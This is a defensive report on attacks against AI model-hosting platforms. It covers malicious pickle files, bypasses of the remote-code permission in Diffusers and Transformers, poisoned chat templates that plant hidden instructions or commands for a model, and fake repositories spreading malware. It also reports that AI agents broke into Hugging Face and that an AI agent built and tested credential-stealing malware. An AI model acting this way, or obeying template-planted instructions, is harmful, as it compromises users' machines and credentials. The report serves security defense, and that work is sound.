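# Attacks on AI model-hosting platforms, and switching models during the response

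## What a model-hosting platform distributes, and who depends on it

A model-hosting platform, or hub, is a service where people publish and download machine-learning models, datasets and the code that goes with them. Hugging Face runs the largest one. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe Hugging Face as the primary global platform for open-weight models since 2019. Some of them work for the company, but Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, cite a separate systematic review that reached the same view.

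A model's weights are the numbers it is made of, which are set during training. People can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed provider. Hubs distribute open-weight models, and organisations load them straight into their own systems, much as programmers have long done with software packages.

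Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) gives the most exact recent count. A scan on 26 November 2026 covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, counted 2.43 million repositories in January and 2.96 million in August, so the hub gained over 800,000 between January and November if the counts are comparable. The firm also reports that about 86% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. On the August figure, that 1.5% is still some 44,000 repositories, more than any company's security staff could vet by hand.

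### What a repository holds

A repository is a versioned collection of files on a hub, owned by a user or organisation account. Its name combines the owner's name and the model's name. Every change creates a new revision with its own identifier, and a download normally gets the latest revision unless the user specifies one. A typical model repository contains most of the following.

| Part | Where it usually sits | What it does |
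|---|---|---|
| Weights | One or more large files, in safetensors, pickle or GGUF format | Hold the learned numbers, often many gigabytes of them |
| Configuration | `config.json` | Gives the type and dimensions of the network, so that software can build it before filling in the weights |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` and related files | Cuts text into numbered pieces that the model can process, and turns its output back into text |
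| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, `tokenizer_config.json` or the metadata of a GGUF file | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
| Code | Python files | Defines a network that the loading library does not know, or does auxiliary work |
| Model card | `README.md` | Describes the model, its uses and its licence to human readers |

The three weight formats differ in what else they can carry. Pickle is a general Python format that can run code when a program opens it. Safetensors stores numbers and metadata but no executable code. GGUF, the usual choice for running a model on a laptop or a single server, packs weights, settings and chat template into one file. According to Düzgün, the file contains, in order, a header, a metadata table, a table of the tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights), some padding and the weights. Loading programs read the byte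 ranges that the header points to and ignore the rest. GGUF repositories are a minority on Hugging Face but take up a lot of storage. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 226,310 of them, holding 2.56 petabytes of weights, or roughly 11 gigabytes each.

The chat template is a program written in Jinja2, a templating language with loops, conditions and variables. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* points out that any chat application must therefore include an interpreter and run the template again with every new message. It gives the example of Google's Gemma 4, whose template is about 250 lines long. So a repository with no Python files may still contain a program that determines what the model reads.

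Hubs also host datasets, in repositories of the same kind. The platform's own machines, called dataset workers, open uploaded files to build previews and other conveniences. Hubs host demo applications too, which Hugging Face calls Spaces. Visitors use them in the browser without downloading anything. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* claims over 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces. The dataset figure agrees with theCUBE Research's count for August, but the Spaces figure is well above its count of 1.44 million. The two sources may count Spaces differently.

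A Space is hosted at the platform's address, which gives it some of the platform's reputation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that the security firm Aikido found 42 phishing pages among the Spaces in October 2026, imitating 28 brands; 23 of the pages were over a year old. In November another firm, JFrog, found 3,501 Spaces that steered visitors towards password-stealing software, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. These campaigns use the hub as cheap, reputable web hosting. Their victims need not be interested in AI models, and the attacks that concern organisations loading models work differently.

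### From a library call to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to sort customer messages by tone and has picked a model on Hugging Face. Before contacting the hub, the developer installs a loading library, commonly Hugging Face's own Transformers, from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The installer also fetches the other packages the library needs. The developer then names the model's repository in one line of code.

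The library sends that name to the hub and fetches the configuration, which specifies the type of network to build. The library uses its own code for that type if it has any. Otherwise, the repository may supply Python code, known as remote code, which the library downloads and runs, normally only with the user's permission. The library then saves the weights in a folder on the developer's disk, opens them and fills the network with the numbers. It also loads the tokenizer and, for a conversational model, the chat template. The model can then answer. All of this happens inside an ordinary process with the developer's own rights, so anything hostile that runs along the way can read the same files, access tokens (secret strings that let a program act as a user or a service) and network connections as the developer.

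Local applications such as Ollama and LM Studio shorten the procedure to a click or a single command, using a GGUF file and their own loaders. Hugging Face's model listing has filters for more than fifty libraries and formats, and for about sixteen applications.

The developer has by now trusted five parties, mostly without noticing:

- the publisher, to have uploaded an honest model and to have kept control of the account;
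- the platform, to deliver the files that the publisher uploaded;
- the loading library, to read those files without dangerous mistakes and with cautious default settings;
- the package registry, to supply the genuine library and its dependencies;
- the developer's own machine, to limit the damage if one of the others fails.

### Four places where an attack can enter

An attacker can enter at the publisher's account, on the platform's own servers, through the packages around the model, or at the loading step.

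An attacker who takes over a respected publisher's account, for instance with a stolen token, can replace files under a name that users already trust. Imitating a publisher is easier. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a lookalike name, a nearly verbatim copy of the genuine model card, and a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. It was among the top trending repositories and showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The platform delivered the files as uploaded, but the familiar name misled users about who had published them.

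Checking a publisher carefully does little to protect a user if an intruder on the platform's servers can alter the files or steal the tokens that the platform holds. Hubs are unusually exposed to intrusion because they open strangers' uploads as part of their normal service. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The packages a model depends on can be malicious even when its repository is clean, and most users see only the top layer of this software. Albumentations, a Python package for altering training images, lists 592 public models, datasets and Spaces on Hugging Face that need it at run time. The count comes from the package's developers, and nothing suggests that the package is unsafe. But anyone who gained control of such a widely used package would reach hundreds of projects without touching a model file.

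The danger of loading a model file depends on both the file and the program and version used to open it. JFrog describes a chat template inside a GGUF file that could run Python code on the user's machine, but only in versions of the library llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72. Later versions, and other programs such as Ollama, open the same file without running the code. Ollama had a different flaw, which *Bleeding Llama* traces to a rewrite of the loader in another programming language. The original loader tracks how many bytes are left in the file and does not read past the end. Ollama's version did not enforce that limit, so a file that declared more data than it held could expose the contents of the machine's memory.

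Real attacks may use more than one entry point. The fake Privacy Filter needed a lookalike account to attract downloads, and then a user willing to run the script.

### Who depends on the hub

Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanning database had flagged for unsafe file formats, hidden backdoors or similar faults. At least one project on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, referred to 3,757 of them, or 22%. The names appeared in over 21,000 places across more than 5,000 code repositories. The flagged models also had 419 descendants, made by training a copy further, and they appeared in 185 software packages and over 1,200 Spaces.

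One of these models classifies the sentiment of a text and has over 655,000 downloads. Its name appears in 449 code repositories, 24 other models derive from it, and 82 Spaces use it. Five projects include it in ready-made production images, and people who install the software may never learn that the model is there.

These numbers could overstate the danger, since a scanner's flag is not proof of an attack and a name in a source file does not show that anyone runs the code. They could also understate it, since the search could not cover private company code, where much of the serious use presumably happens. Perhaps more telling, Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the recurring ways in which programmers loaded flagged models included a check on where the model came from. Programmers relied on the library's default settings or switched the safeguards off. The method looks for common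 patterns, so it could miss a few careful projects, but the result very likely describes normal practice.

Publishers depend on the hub as well. Ai2 (2026), a research institute that releases its models with their training data, announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes. Moving a collection of that size elsewhere would take substantial work. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025. By September 2026, Nvidia was citing more than 18 million people and over 200,000 companies, figures that UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* relays from CNBC.

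Other hubs include Ollama's public library for its own application, Alibaba's ModelScope, which is prominent in China, and Google's Kaggle, which hosts models next to its datasets and competitions. None has authority over the others, so a file removed from one can remain available on another. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report, found on 29 November that Ollama was still offering a malicious file that Hugging Face had already disabled. The file's digital fingerprint matched exactly. Removing a file from a hub also doesn't delete copies on users' disks.

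The chip maker Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face. In September 2026 it confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company, as Hale (2026) reported in *'The planets aligned'*. The price is about $12.93 billion, which Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* breaks down into roughly $11.9 billion for investors and up to about $1 billion to retain staff.

Nvidia expects to close its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. In late October, Reuters reported that the US Department of Justice was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, in a story NDTV carried as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, which raised doubts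 about the plan, but Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* gave the same closing date afterwards. He was back in the post by the time of a Senate hearing described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*. Huang has promised that the hub will stay open to the whole industry and will not require Nvidia's chips.

### Closed models as a second supply chain

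An organisation that uses only closed models avoids much of this. It downloads no weights, so no hostile model file reaches its machines. Its software sends a request to the provider, whose servers run the model and return an answer. The organisation still installs packages from public registries and holds a token that a thief could use. It also relies on the provider to keep the service running, to secure the provider's own systems, and to go on accepting the organisation as a customer and allowing its work.

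Each part of that reliance can fail. The service may go down. The provider may change the model without changing its name, withdraw it, or close the customer's account. An intruder may compromise the provider or the tool through which the customer reaches it. The guardrails, which are the refusals and filters that stop a model from handling requests judged dangerous, may block a legitimate task. The customer has no copy of the weights to fall back on and cannot inspect what changed.

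A downloaded open-weight model keeps working after its publisher deletes the repository, as long as the organisation using it has the file and the hardware to run it. Mint describes a policy letter of July 2026 in which 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, argued that downloadable models give businesses more control over the technology. Several signatories distribute such models and have an interest in the argument, but they are right on this narrow point. An organisation can also have an outside company run an open-weight model for it. It then depends on a service, but it can take the same weights to another provider or run them in-house.

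Many organisations use both supply chains, sometimes for the same task. A security team may ask a closed model to help examine a suspicious file from a hub, and the model may refuse because the file contains an attack.

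## Know what can run when a model is loaded

A model file can take over a machine only if the software that opens it executes something in the file. Four kinds of content in a repository can be executed this way: weights saved as pickle, Python files supplied by the publisher, configuration fields that send the library to such files, and the chat template. File formats and library settings can block each of them. But between April 2025 and September 2026, researchers published ways around several of these settings, so the version of the loading library matters as much as the setting.

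### Pickle files

Pickle can save almost any Python object and restore it later. Many objects can be restored only by calling a function that rebuilds them, so a pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on a stack. Others look up a Python function by name, or call that function with values from the stack. An ordinary weights file uses these instructions to rebuild tensors.

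The format lets a file name any function, so an attacker can name one that starts another program. Python will call that function while it is still reading the file, so the attacker's code has already run by the time the developer has a model to inspect. Deleting the model doesn't undo what the code did.

PyTorch, the library developers use to build most of these models, has long saved weights as pickle, usually in files ending in `.bin`, `.pt`, `.pth` or `.ckpt`. Its loading function has a `weights_only` setting, which blocks every function outside a short list needed to rebuild tensors. This greatly reduces the risk, but pickle can still call functions, so a mistake in the restricted mode can let a file run harmful code. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes such a mistake from April 2025, CVE-2025-32434 (a CVE number identifies a publicly recorded software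 flaw), which let a crafted file run code even with the setting on. The US National Vulnerability Database rated its severity at 9.8 out of 10. PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw and made the restricted mode the default.

A model's weights may also come with pickle files. A training run saves its progress in checkpoints, which hold the weights and whatever else the run needs to resume, such as the state of its random-number generator. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a flaw in Transformers that meant a malicious random-state file, `rng_state.pth`, could run code when a user loaded it. Version 5.0.0rc3 fixes the flaw. A team that resumes training from someone else's checkpoint may therefore open a pickle file even if the weights are in safetensors. Scanners check pickle files for dangerous function names, but attackers can evade the scanners.

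### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. Because the format has no instruction for calling a function, it offers stronger protection than pickle's restricted mode, which relies on a list of permitted functions that an attacker can try to get around.

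Safetensors protects only the weights, though. A repository with safetensors weights can still contain Python files, a hostile configuration or a hostile chat template, and the library flaws described below do not depend on the format of the weights. The loader can also have bugs, as Ollama's GGUF loader did. The weights themselves may be designed to make the model misbehave, for example by giving wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears, and no file format can rule that out.

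Converting old weights to safetensors also carries a risk, because someone has to open the original file first. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion function in Transformers that used text from the checkpoint to execute Python code without properly validating that text, so a user who converted a malicious checkpoint ran the attacker's code. An older report, TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*, describes HiddenLayer's finding that attackers could abuse Hugging Face's own conversion tool to hijack models. It is safer to download a safetensors file made by the original publisher. If none exists, it is safer to convert the weights on a machine that holds no tokens or private data.

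### Remote code and the permission to run it

Some models need remote code because the Transformers library has no code for their type of network. The publisher puts a Python file in the repository and names the file and the class to use in the model's configuration. The library downloads the file and imports it. Importing a Python file runs the statements in it, so the publisher's code runs during loading, before anyone prompts the model.

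Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, works in much the same way. It combines components, such as a tokenizer and a part that turns numbers into pixels, into an object called a pipeline. The configuration usually names a pipeline built into the library, but it can point to a Python file in the repository instead.

Both libraries have a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that is off by default. When it is off, loading should stop if the configuration calls for the publisher's code, so that the user has a chance to review the code before it runs. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the error message, which names the Python file, links to it, and tells the user how to allow it.

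The setting does not examine or confine the code. Once the user allows the code to run, it has all the user's rights on that machine. The permission also covers whatever the repository contains at the time of loading. If a developer reads a harmless file on Monday and allows it, the same line of the developer's program will accept a different file on Friday unless that line specifies a revision.

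Many organisations base their policy on leaving the setting off. Nguyen and colleagues found that programmers usually load models without checking their origin, and for those programmers, leaving it off may be the only protection. This protection failed in several ways in 2026.

### The Diffusers flaws

Zaban and Shani, who work for the security firm Zafran, published their analysis of Diffusers on 27 July 2026. The Hacker News puts the library's downloads that month at more than 8.1 million. The analysis covers three CVE numbers, two for flaws that Zafran found and one for a group of three variants that a GitHub user called Vancir reported. All of them come from the order in which Diffusers did its work:

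1. A download function fetched the configuration file from the hub.
2. The same function checked whether the model needed custom code. If it did, and the user had not given permission, loading stopped.
3. The function fetched the rest of the repository into a folder on the user's disk.
4. The main loading function read the configuration again, this time from the folder.
5. It worked out which Python file to use, if any, and imported it.

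Diffusers checked permission in step 2 but ran the code in step 5 without checking again. An attacker only needed a case where step 5 would find code that step 2 had missed.

Exploiting CVE-2026-44827 (severity 8.8) required no precise timing. Users can name a custom pipeline when loading a model, but most don't, and Python represents the missing name with the value `None`. The check in step 2 correctly treated `None` as no custom pipeline, but step 5 converted it to text and looked for a file called `None.py`. As OSV's *PYSEC-2026-41* (2026) explains, a repository containing that file could run code on the machine of anyone who loaded it, even if its configuration looked ordinary. The load could also return a working pipeline, so the user might notice nothing. Finding `None.py` in a downloaded repository is a good reason to investigate, since an honest publisher is unlikely to choose that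 name.

CVE-2026-45804, rated 7.5, is a race condition between the publisher and the user's machine. Steps 1 and 3 were separate requests to the hub, and by default each fetched the newest revision. If the publisher changed the repository between them, the check covered the old configuration, but the later steps used the new configuration and the new code published with it. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds in local tests, and OSV's advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), gives about 0.5 seconds. Either gap is too short to catch one chosen victim reliably, but an attacker who kept changing a popular repository's files and changing them back could expect to catch some of the people downloading it.

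The race also required the attacker to control the repository, as its owner or through a stolen account. Users were safe if they had specified an exact revision, because both requests then returned the same content, or if they already had all the files on disk. Anyone who began a download while the hostile version was in place would have received the normal refusal. A permission error that appears once and disappears on the next attempt may therefore be a sign of this attack, though it could also come from a publisher correcting a mistake.

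The third vulnerability, CVE-2026-44513, is also rated 8.8. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three variants. In the first, the user loaded a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another. Diffusers checked the first repository's list of files for custom code, but ran code from the second. In the second variant, the model was already in a local folder and only the pipeline came from the hub. Loading from a folder skipped the download function and therefore the permission check. In the third, everything was in the local folder, including Python files for individual components, and Diffusers ran those files without the user's permission.

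This last variant matters to organisations that copy models to internal storage before using them. Loading from a local folder protected them from the race, since nobody could change the files between the two steps, but it also skipped the permission check. A model that Diffusers would have blocked when loading from the hub could therefore run its code when loaded from the company's disk.

### Why version 0.38.0 closes these variants

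Diffusers 0.38.0 moves the permission check from the download function to the function that fetches Python files for import. According to OSV, every such file passes through that function, whether it comes from a local folder, the hub or a community-maintained mirror. The check now covers the file the library is about to run, instead of relying on an earlier prediction of what it would run.

That one change deals with all five cases. The library now checks for permission when it tries to import a file, whether the file is called `None.py` (however the library arrived at that name), appeared during the race, came from a second repository, or is in a local folder. If the user has not given permission, loading stops with an error. The published descriptions do not mention any change that joins the two requests to the hub, so a repository might still change halfway through a download, but new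 code that arrived this way would now need permission.

The repair does not protect a user who has already given permission. It also works only if, as claimed, all imported code passes through this one function. A future feature that imported code by another route would need its own check.

The maintainers advise anyone who cannot upgrade immediately to load only audited sources, read the code of any pipeline that comes from a second repository, and look for unexpected Python files in local folders. They describe these as partial measures and recommend upgrading.

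Zafran reported the two flaws it found on 19 March. Zaban and Shani date the fixed version to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. Zaban and Shani say the race condition's CVE was published on 20 May, but the US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-45804 Detail* (2026), is dated 15 July. An organisation that waited for the NVD entry before upgrading did so about eleven weeks later than it could have.

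As of 27 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) listed no evidence that anyone had exploited the race. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims of a silent attack have little to report and a publisher can remove the hostile revision afterwards.

### The related flaw in Transformers

Zaban and Shani reported a similar race in Transformers, which affects people who have turned `trust_remote_code` on. When Transformers fetches the configuration, it records the exact revision so that later requests can use the same one. On some loading paths, it failed to pass the revision to the function that fetches the Python code, so that function requested whichever revision was newest by then. If the publisher had changed the code in the meantime, the user would run a file they had not agreed to. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new version of the file but runs the code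 anyway.

Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw. Neither Zaban and Shani nor Mascellino gives a CVE number or a patched version for it, so it is prudent to assume that it remains open. The Transformers flaws with CVE numbers discussed here are different. Specifying an exact revision removes the race condition. If the code comes from a separate repository, the user also has to pin that repository's revision with the `code_revision` setting.

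### A configuration field that fetched code

GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) describes a more direct failure in Transformers, in which one field in `config.json` could make the library download and run a stranger's Python code even with `trust_remote_code` off. The advisory rates the severity at 7.8. Underhill's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (2026) brought the flaw to wider notice on 5 June 2026.

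The flaw arose from a feature that speeds up attention, a calculation on which language models spend much of their time. Since March 2025, Transformers has been able to fetch specialised routines for this calculation, called kernels, from the hub as Python packages. Pluto Security, whose researchers found the flaw, traced the path from the configuration file to the running code. Transformers copied every field in the file into an object in memory, including fields its developers had intended only for internal use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the attention routine. If its value had the form of a repository name, the library downloaded the package from that repository and imported it, and the permission setting did not cover this path.

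The developers had seen part of the danger. Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a configuration and cleaned up the public version of the field when it read one. But it did not remove the internal field when it read a configuration, which left the danger in place.

The advisory lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, says it affects only versions from 4.56.0 up to but not including 5.3.0, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. Pluto's account is more convincing because it identifies the change that introduced the vulnerable path in August 2025. However, versions before 4.56.0 have other flaws, so the narrower range is not a reason to keep using them.

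Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the roughly six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the `kernels` package, less than 1% as many. It argues that the requirement for `kernels` concentrated the risk on valuable machines with graphics processors. That is plausible, but the requirement must also have considerably reduced the number of exposed machines. Neither figure is a count of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

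Version 5.3.0 ignores the dangerous field, and a similar one, when it reads a configuration. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's own `kernels-community` organisation. Pluto Security criticises the first change because it blocks two known fields and allows all others, when a list of permitted fields would be safer. The second change is more robust because, like the Diffusers repair, it checks permission at the point where code enters. Another route to the same kernel loader would still trigger the check.

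Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the first report. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability among several kernel fixes but gave no severity or CVE number. The CVE record followed 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads. Users can search their downloaded `config.json` files for `_attn_implementation_internal`. Transformers leaves this field out when it saves a configuration, so a file that contains it is suspicious.

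Two further flaws affect the same permission. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns LightGlue, a model type that matches points between images. A LightGlue model's configuration could set its own value for `trust_remote_code`, and Transformers used that value instead of the user's for a second, nested load, so a publisher could in effect grant permission on the user's behalf. Version 5.5.0 fixes this. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a less serious flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which saved a repository's Python files to disk before asking for consent. Saving the files does not run them, but other software on the machine might later run them. Versions of Transformers later than 5.8.1 avoid every numbered flaw in this section that affects the library's loading functions.

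### Chat templates

Model developers write chat templates as Jinja2 programs because plain text with blanks to fill in can't do everything a template must. A template has to mark where each speaker's turn begins, add the system instructions, describe any tools, and leave out parts that do not apply.

Jinja2 templates work on Python objects, whose internal attributes lead to other parts of the running program. Without restrictions, a template can follow those attributes to functions that open files or start programs. The llama-cpp-python flaw that JFrog described existed because older versions ran templates without a sandbox. Templates need the same care on servers, since a template flaw also played a part in the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

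Jinja2's sandbox checks each attribute a template tries to read and each function it tries to call. It blocks access to internal attributes and calls to functions that the application has marked as unsafe. A stricter version, which Transformers uses, also prevents the template from changing the lists and dictionaries it receives. The template can still loop over messages and assemble text, which is all a legitimate template needs. The sandbox does little to limit memory or processing time, so a malicious template may still stall the application. Some applications written in other languages use their own template engines, which don't give templates access to Python objects.

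The sandbox also does not check what the text means. A template can add an instruction that the user never sees, perhaps only when a message mentions a certain subject. In a simple chat, the result might be a misleading answer or a link to a harmful site. If the model can run commands or send email, the hidden instruction could lead it to do so, even if the template engine has no flaw. The best defence is to compare the template with the one from the model's original developer, or to load the original instead.

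The malicious GGUF models found on Hugging Face in November 2026 included poisoned templates. Faisal reports that an account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models, on 22 and 24 November, and that each also contained an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last tensor. Ordinary loaders ignore that part of the file, so the program would run only if something else extracted and started it. A template sandbox would have left both the hidden program and the template's text in place.

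### Formats, settings and remaining risks

| Format or part | What can execute | Safer setting | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights and checkpoints | Any Python function that the file names, during opening | Use safetensors; if that is impossible, PyTorch 2.6 or later with `weights_only=True` | New ways around the restricted mode; pickle files stored beside safe weights |
| Safetensors weights | Nothing in the file | `use_safetensors=True`, so that the library does not fall back on pickle | Loader bugs; harmful behaviour in the model itself; the rest of the repository |
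| Remote code | The publisher's Python files, with the user's rights | Leave `trust_remote_code` off; if a model needs it, read the code and fix the revision | New bypasses; hostile code that a reviewer overlooks |
| Configuration file | Nothing directly, but its fields can make a library fetch and import code | Diffusers 0.38.0 or later; Transformers later than 5.8.1 | Other fields with effects that nobody has yet noticed |
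| Chat template | The template's own logic; without a sandbox, potentially any Python function | An application that sandboxes templates; the original developer's template | Hidden instructions to the model; heavy use of memory or processing time |
| GGUF file | The chat template inside it | A current version of the loading program, with the same precautions for the template | Loader bugs; programs hidden in parts of the file that loaders ignore |

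## Check who published the repository

Loader settings don't protect someone who runs a publisher's script manually. The fake Privacy Filter repository of May 2026 came with instructions to run a script by hand, and its victims could have avoided it by checking which account owned it.

### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to find and remove personal information in text. The genuine repository is `openai/privacy-filter`. The copy was `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which differed only in the owner's name before the slash.

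HiddenLayer found the copy on 7 May. The copy's model card linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The only difference from the original text was an instruction to download the whole repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

The script first built a dummy model and printed fake training results, so it looked like an ordinary loader. A function with a name that suggested it checked file integrity then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change that command at any time without touching the repository, so reviewing the files could not reveal what the script would do later. On Windows, the command fetched further programs, which tried to get administrator rights, exempted their own files from Microsoft's virus scanner and started a password stealer. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without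 an error message.

The stealer collected passwords and session cookies saved in browsers, as well as Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, screenshots, and files used for remote connections. A session cookie shows a website that a user has already logged in, so a thief who has one may not need the password or the second login step. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the machine without logging in to anything from it first, and to replace every credential stored on it.

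The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads, or roughly 226 a minute. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated, and its evidence on the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern.

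The evidence that the download count was inflated is less direct, because a program can download files repeatedly without leaving account names to examine. But an attacker who arranged some 650 false likes probably inflated the downloads too. Real users then found the copy at the top of a list that many people treat as a recommendation.

### Fake Qwen2 models

A campaign that began in September 2026 imitated much less famous models, small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Pluto Security's findings in Russian. The attacker wanted the graphics processors of servers that run Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for serving models to other software.

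The most downloaded repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. It held a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. The script also removed rival miners, and some versions gave the attacker remote access to the server. The attack relied on remote code, so it affected only users who had turned on `trust_remote_code`.

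*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes an earlier case, from March 2026, in which the whole supposed model was one pickle file of 10.2 kilobytes. It had 108 downloads in three days. A look at the file list would have exposed the fake, because even a small language model with half a billion parameters takes up about a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter. Genuine test models can also be very small, so the useful comparison is with the original developer's files. This check catches only careless attackers, since anyone can copy real weights into a malicious repository.

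Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Pluto Security published its report, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account, `htt0118`, was still available. A company that blocks known bad publishers will always be late in a case like this. A list of approved publishers avoids that problem because it excludes new accounts by default.

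### The AI agent that published malware

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published what appeared to be an adapted version of Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake. The agent was ARTEX, a system for offensive security work that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. Nobody has identified the person who directed it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays JFrog's account.

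The files contained code that collected passwords and keys from any server that loaded the files, then uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. Fourteen seconds after publication, the agent ran the code on its own machine as a test, which uploaded its own OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog learned much of what it knows about the operation from this mistake.

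The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a loading program would handle them. Five hours after the first model, it published a fake Mistral model with no weights that seemed aimed at one particular model-serving system. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The two places set aside for stolen data were empty, and JFrog knows of no real victim.

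By the time the second model appeared, the account had changed its name from `hfusr5488184`, which looks machine-made, to `akashdutta1030`, which could easily belong to a person. The account's internal number stayed the same, so investigators should record that number as well as the name. For someone choosing a model, the plainer warning was that the account was new and had no evident connection with Meta or Mistral.

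### Downloads are not victims

TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the Privacy Filter copy had delivered malware to more than 240,000 computers. That figure is an inflated download count, and not every download caused an infection. A computer could be infected only if someone followed the instructions and ran the script on Windows.

Düzgün makes a similar leap in the headline, which calls the 2,428 downloads of the five malicious GGUF models found in November "victims". At first, nothing in the two Mir2k models launched their hidden Windows program. On 26 November the publisher changed the models' chat templates so that each reply began with a command to unpack and run the program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that earlier copies lack this trigger. Even with the later version,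 the program ran only if a user pasted the command into a terminal or let an AI agent run it.

A case from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, allows a rough comparison of downloads with thefts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated npm Malware Leaks Its Own GitHub Token* describes a malicious package whose author had left a personal GitHub token in the code, which let the security firm OX Security watch stolen files arrive. The package had 676 downloads but only about seven theft sessions, most of them apparently the author's own tests. A single package can't give a general rate, but this one shows that download counts may greatly overstate the harm.

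| Case | Downloads | What is known about victims | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter copy, May 2026 | About 244,000, probably inflated | No count of people who ran the script | HiddenLayer |
| npm package | 676 | About seven theft sessions, mostly tests | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Fake Qwen2 models, September and October 2026 | Over 32,000, including 28,412 for one repository | Nine machines seen mining, probably in one cluster | Antipov |
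| Five GGUF models, November 2026 | 2,428 by 27 November | No count; early Mir2k copies lacked the trigger | ThreatRoundup |

The nine machines in the Qwen2 case stopped mining after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator intervened. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. Nine machines could hardly have mined that much in six minutes, so there were probably other victims, unless the wallet also received money from another source.

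### When the name looks right

Checking the owner's name would have exposed `Open-OSS`, but it protects less against an attacker who takes over an abandoned name, opens a convincing organisation account or steals a genuine publisher's token.

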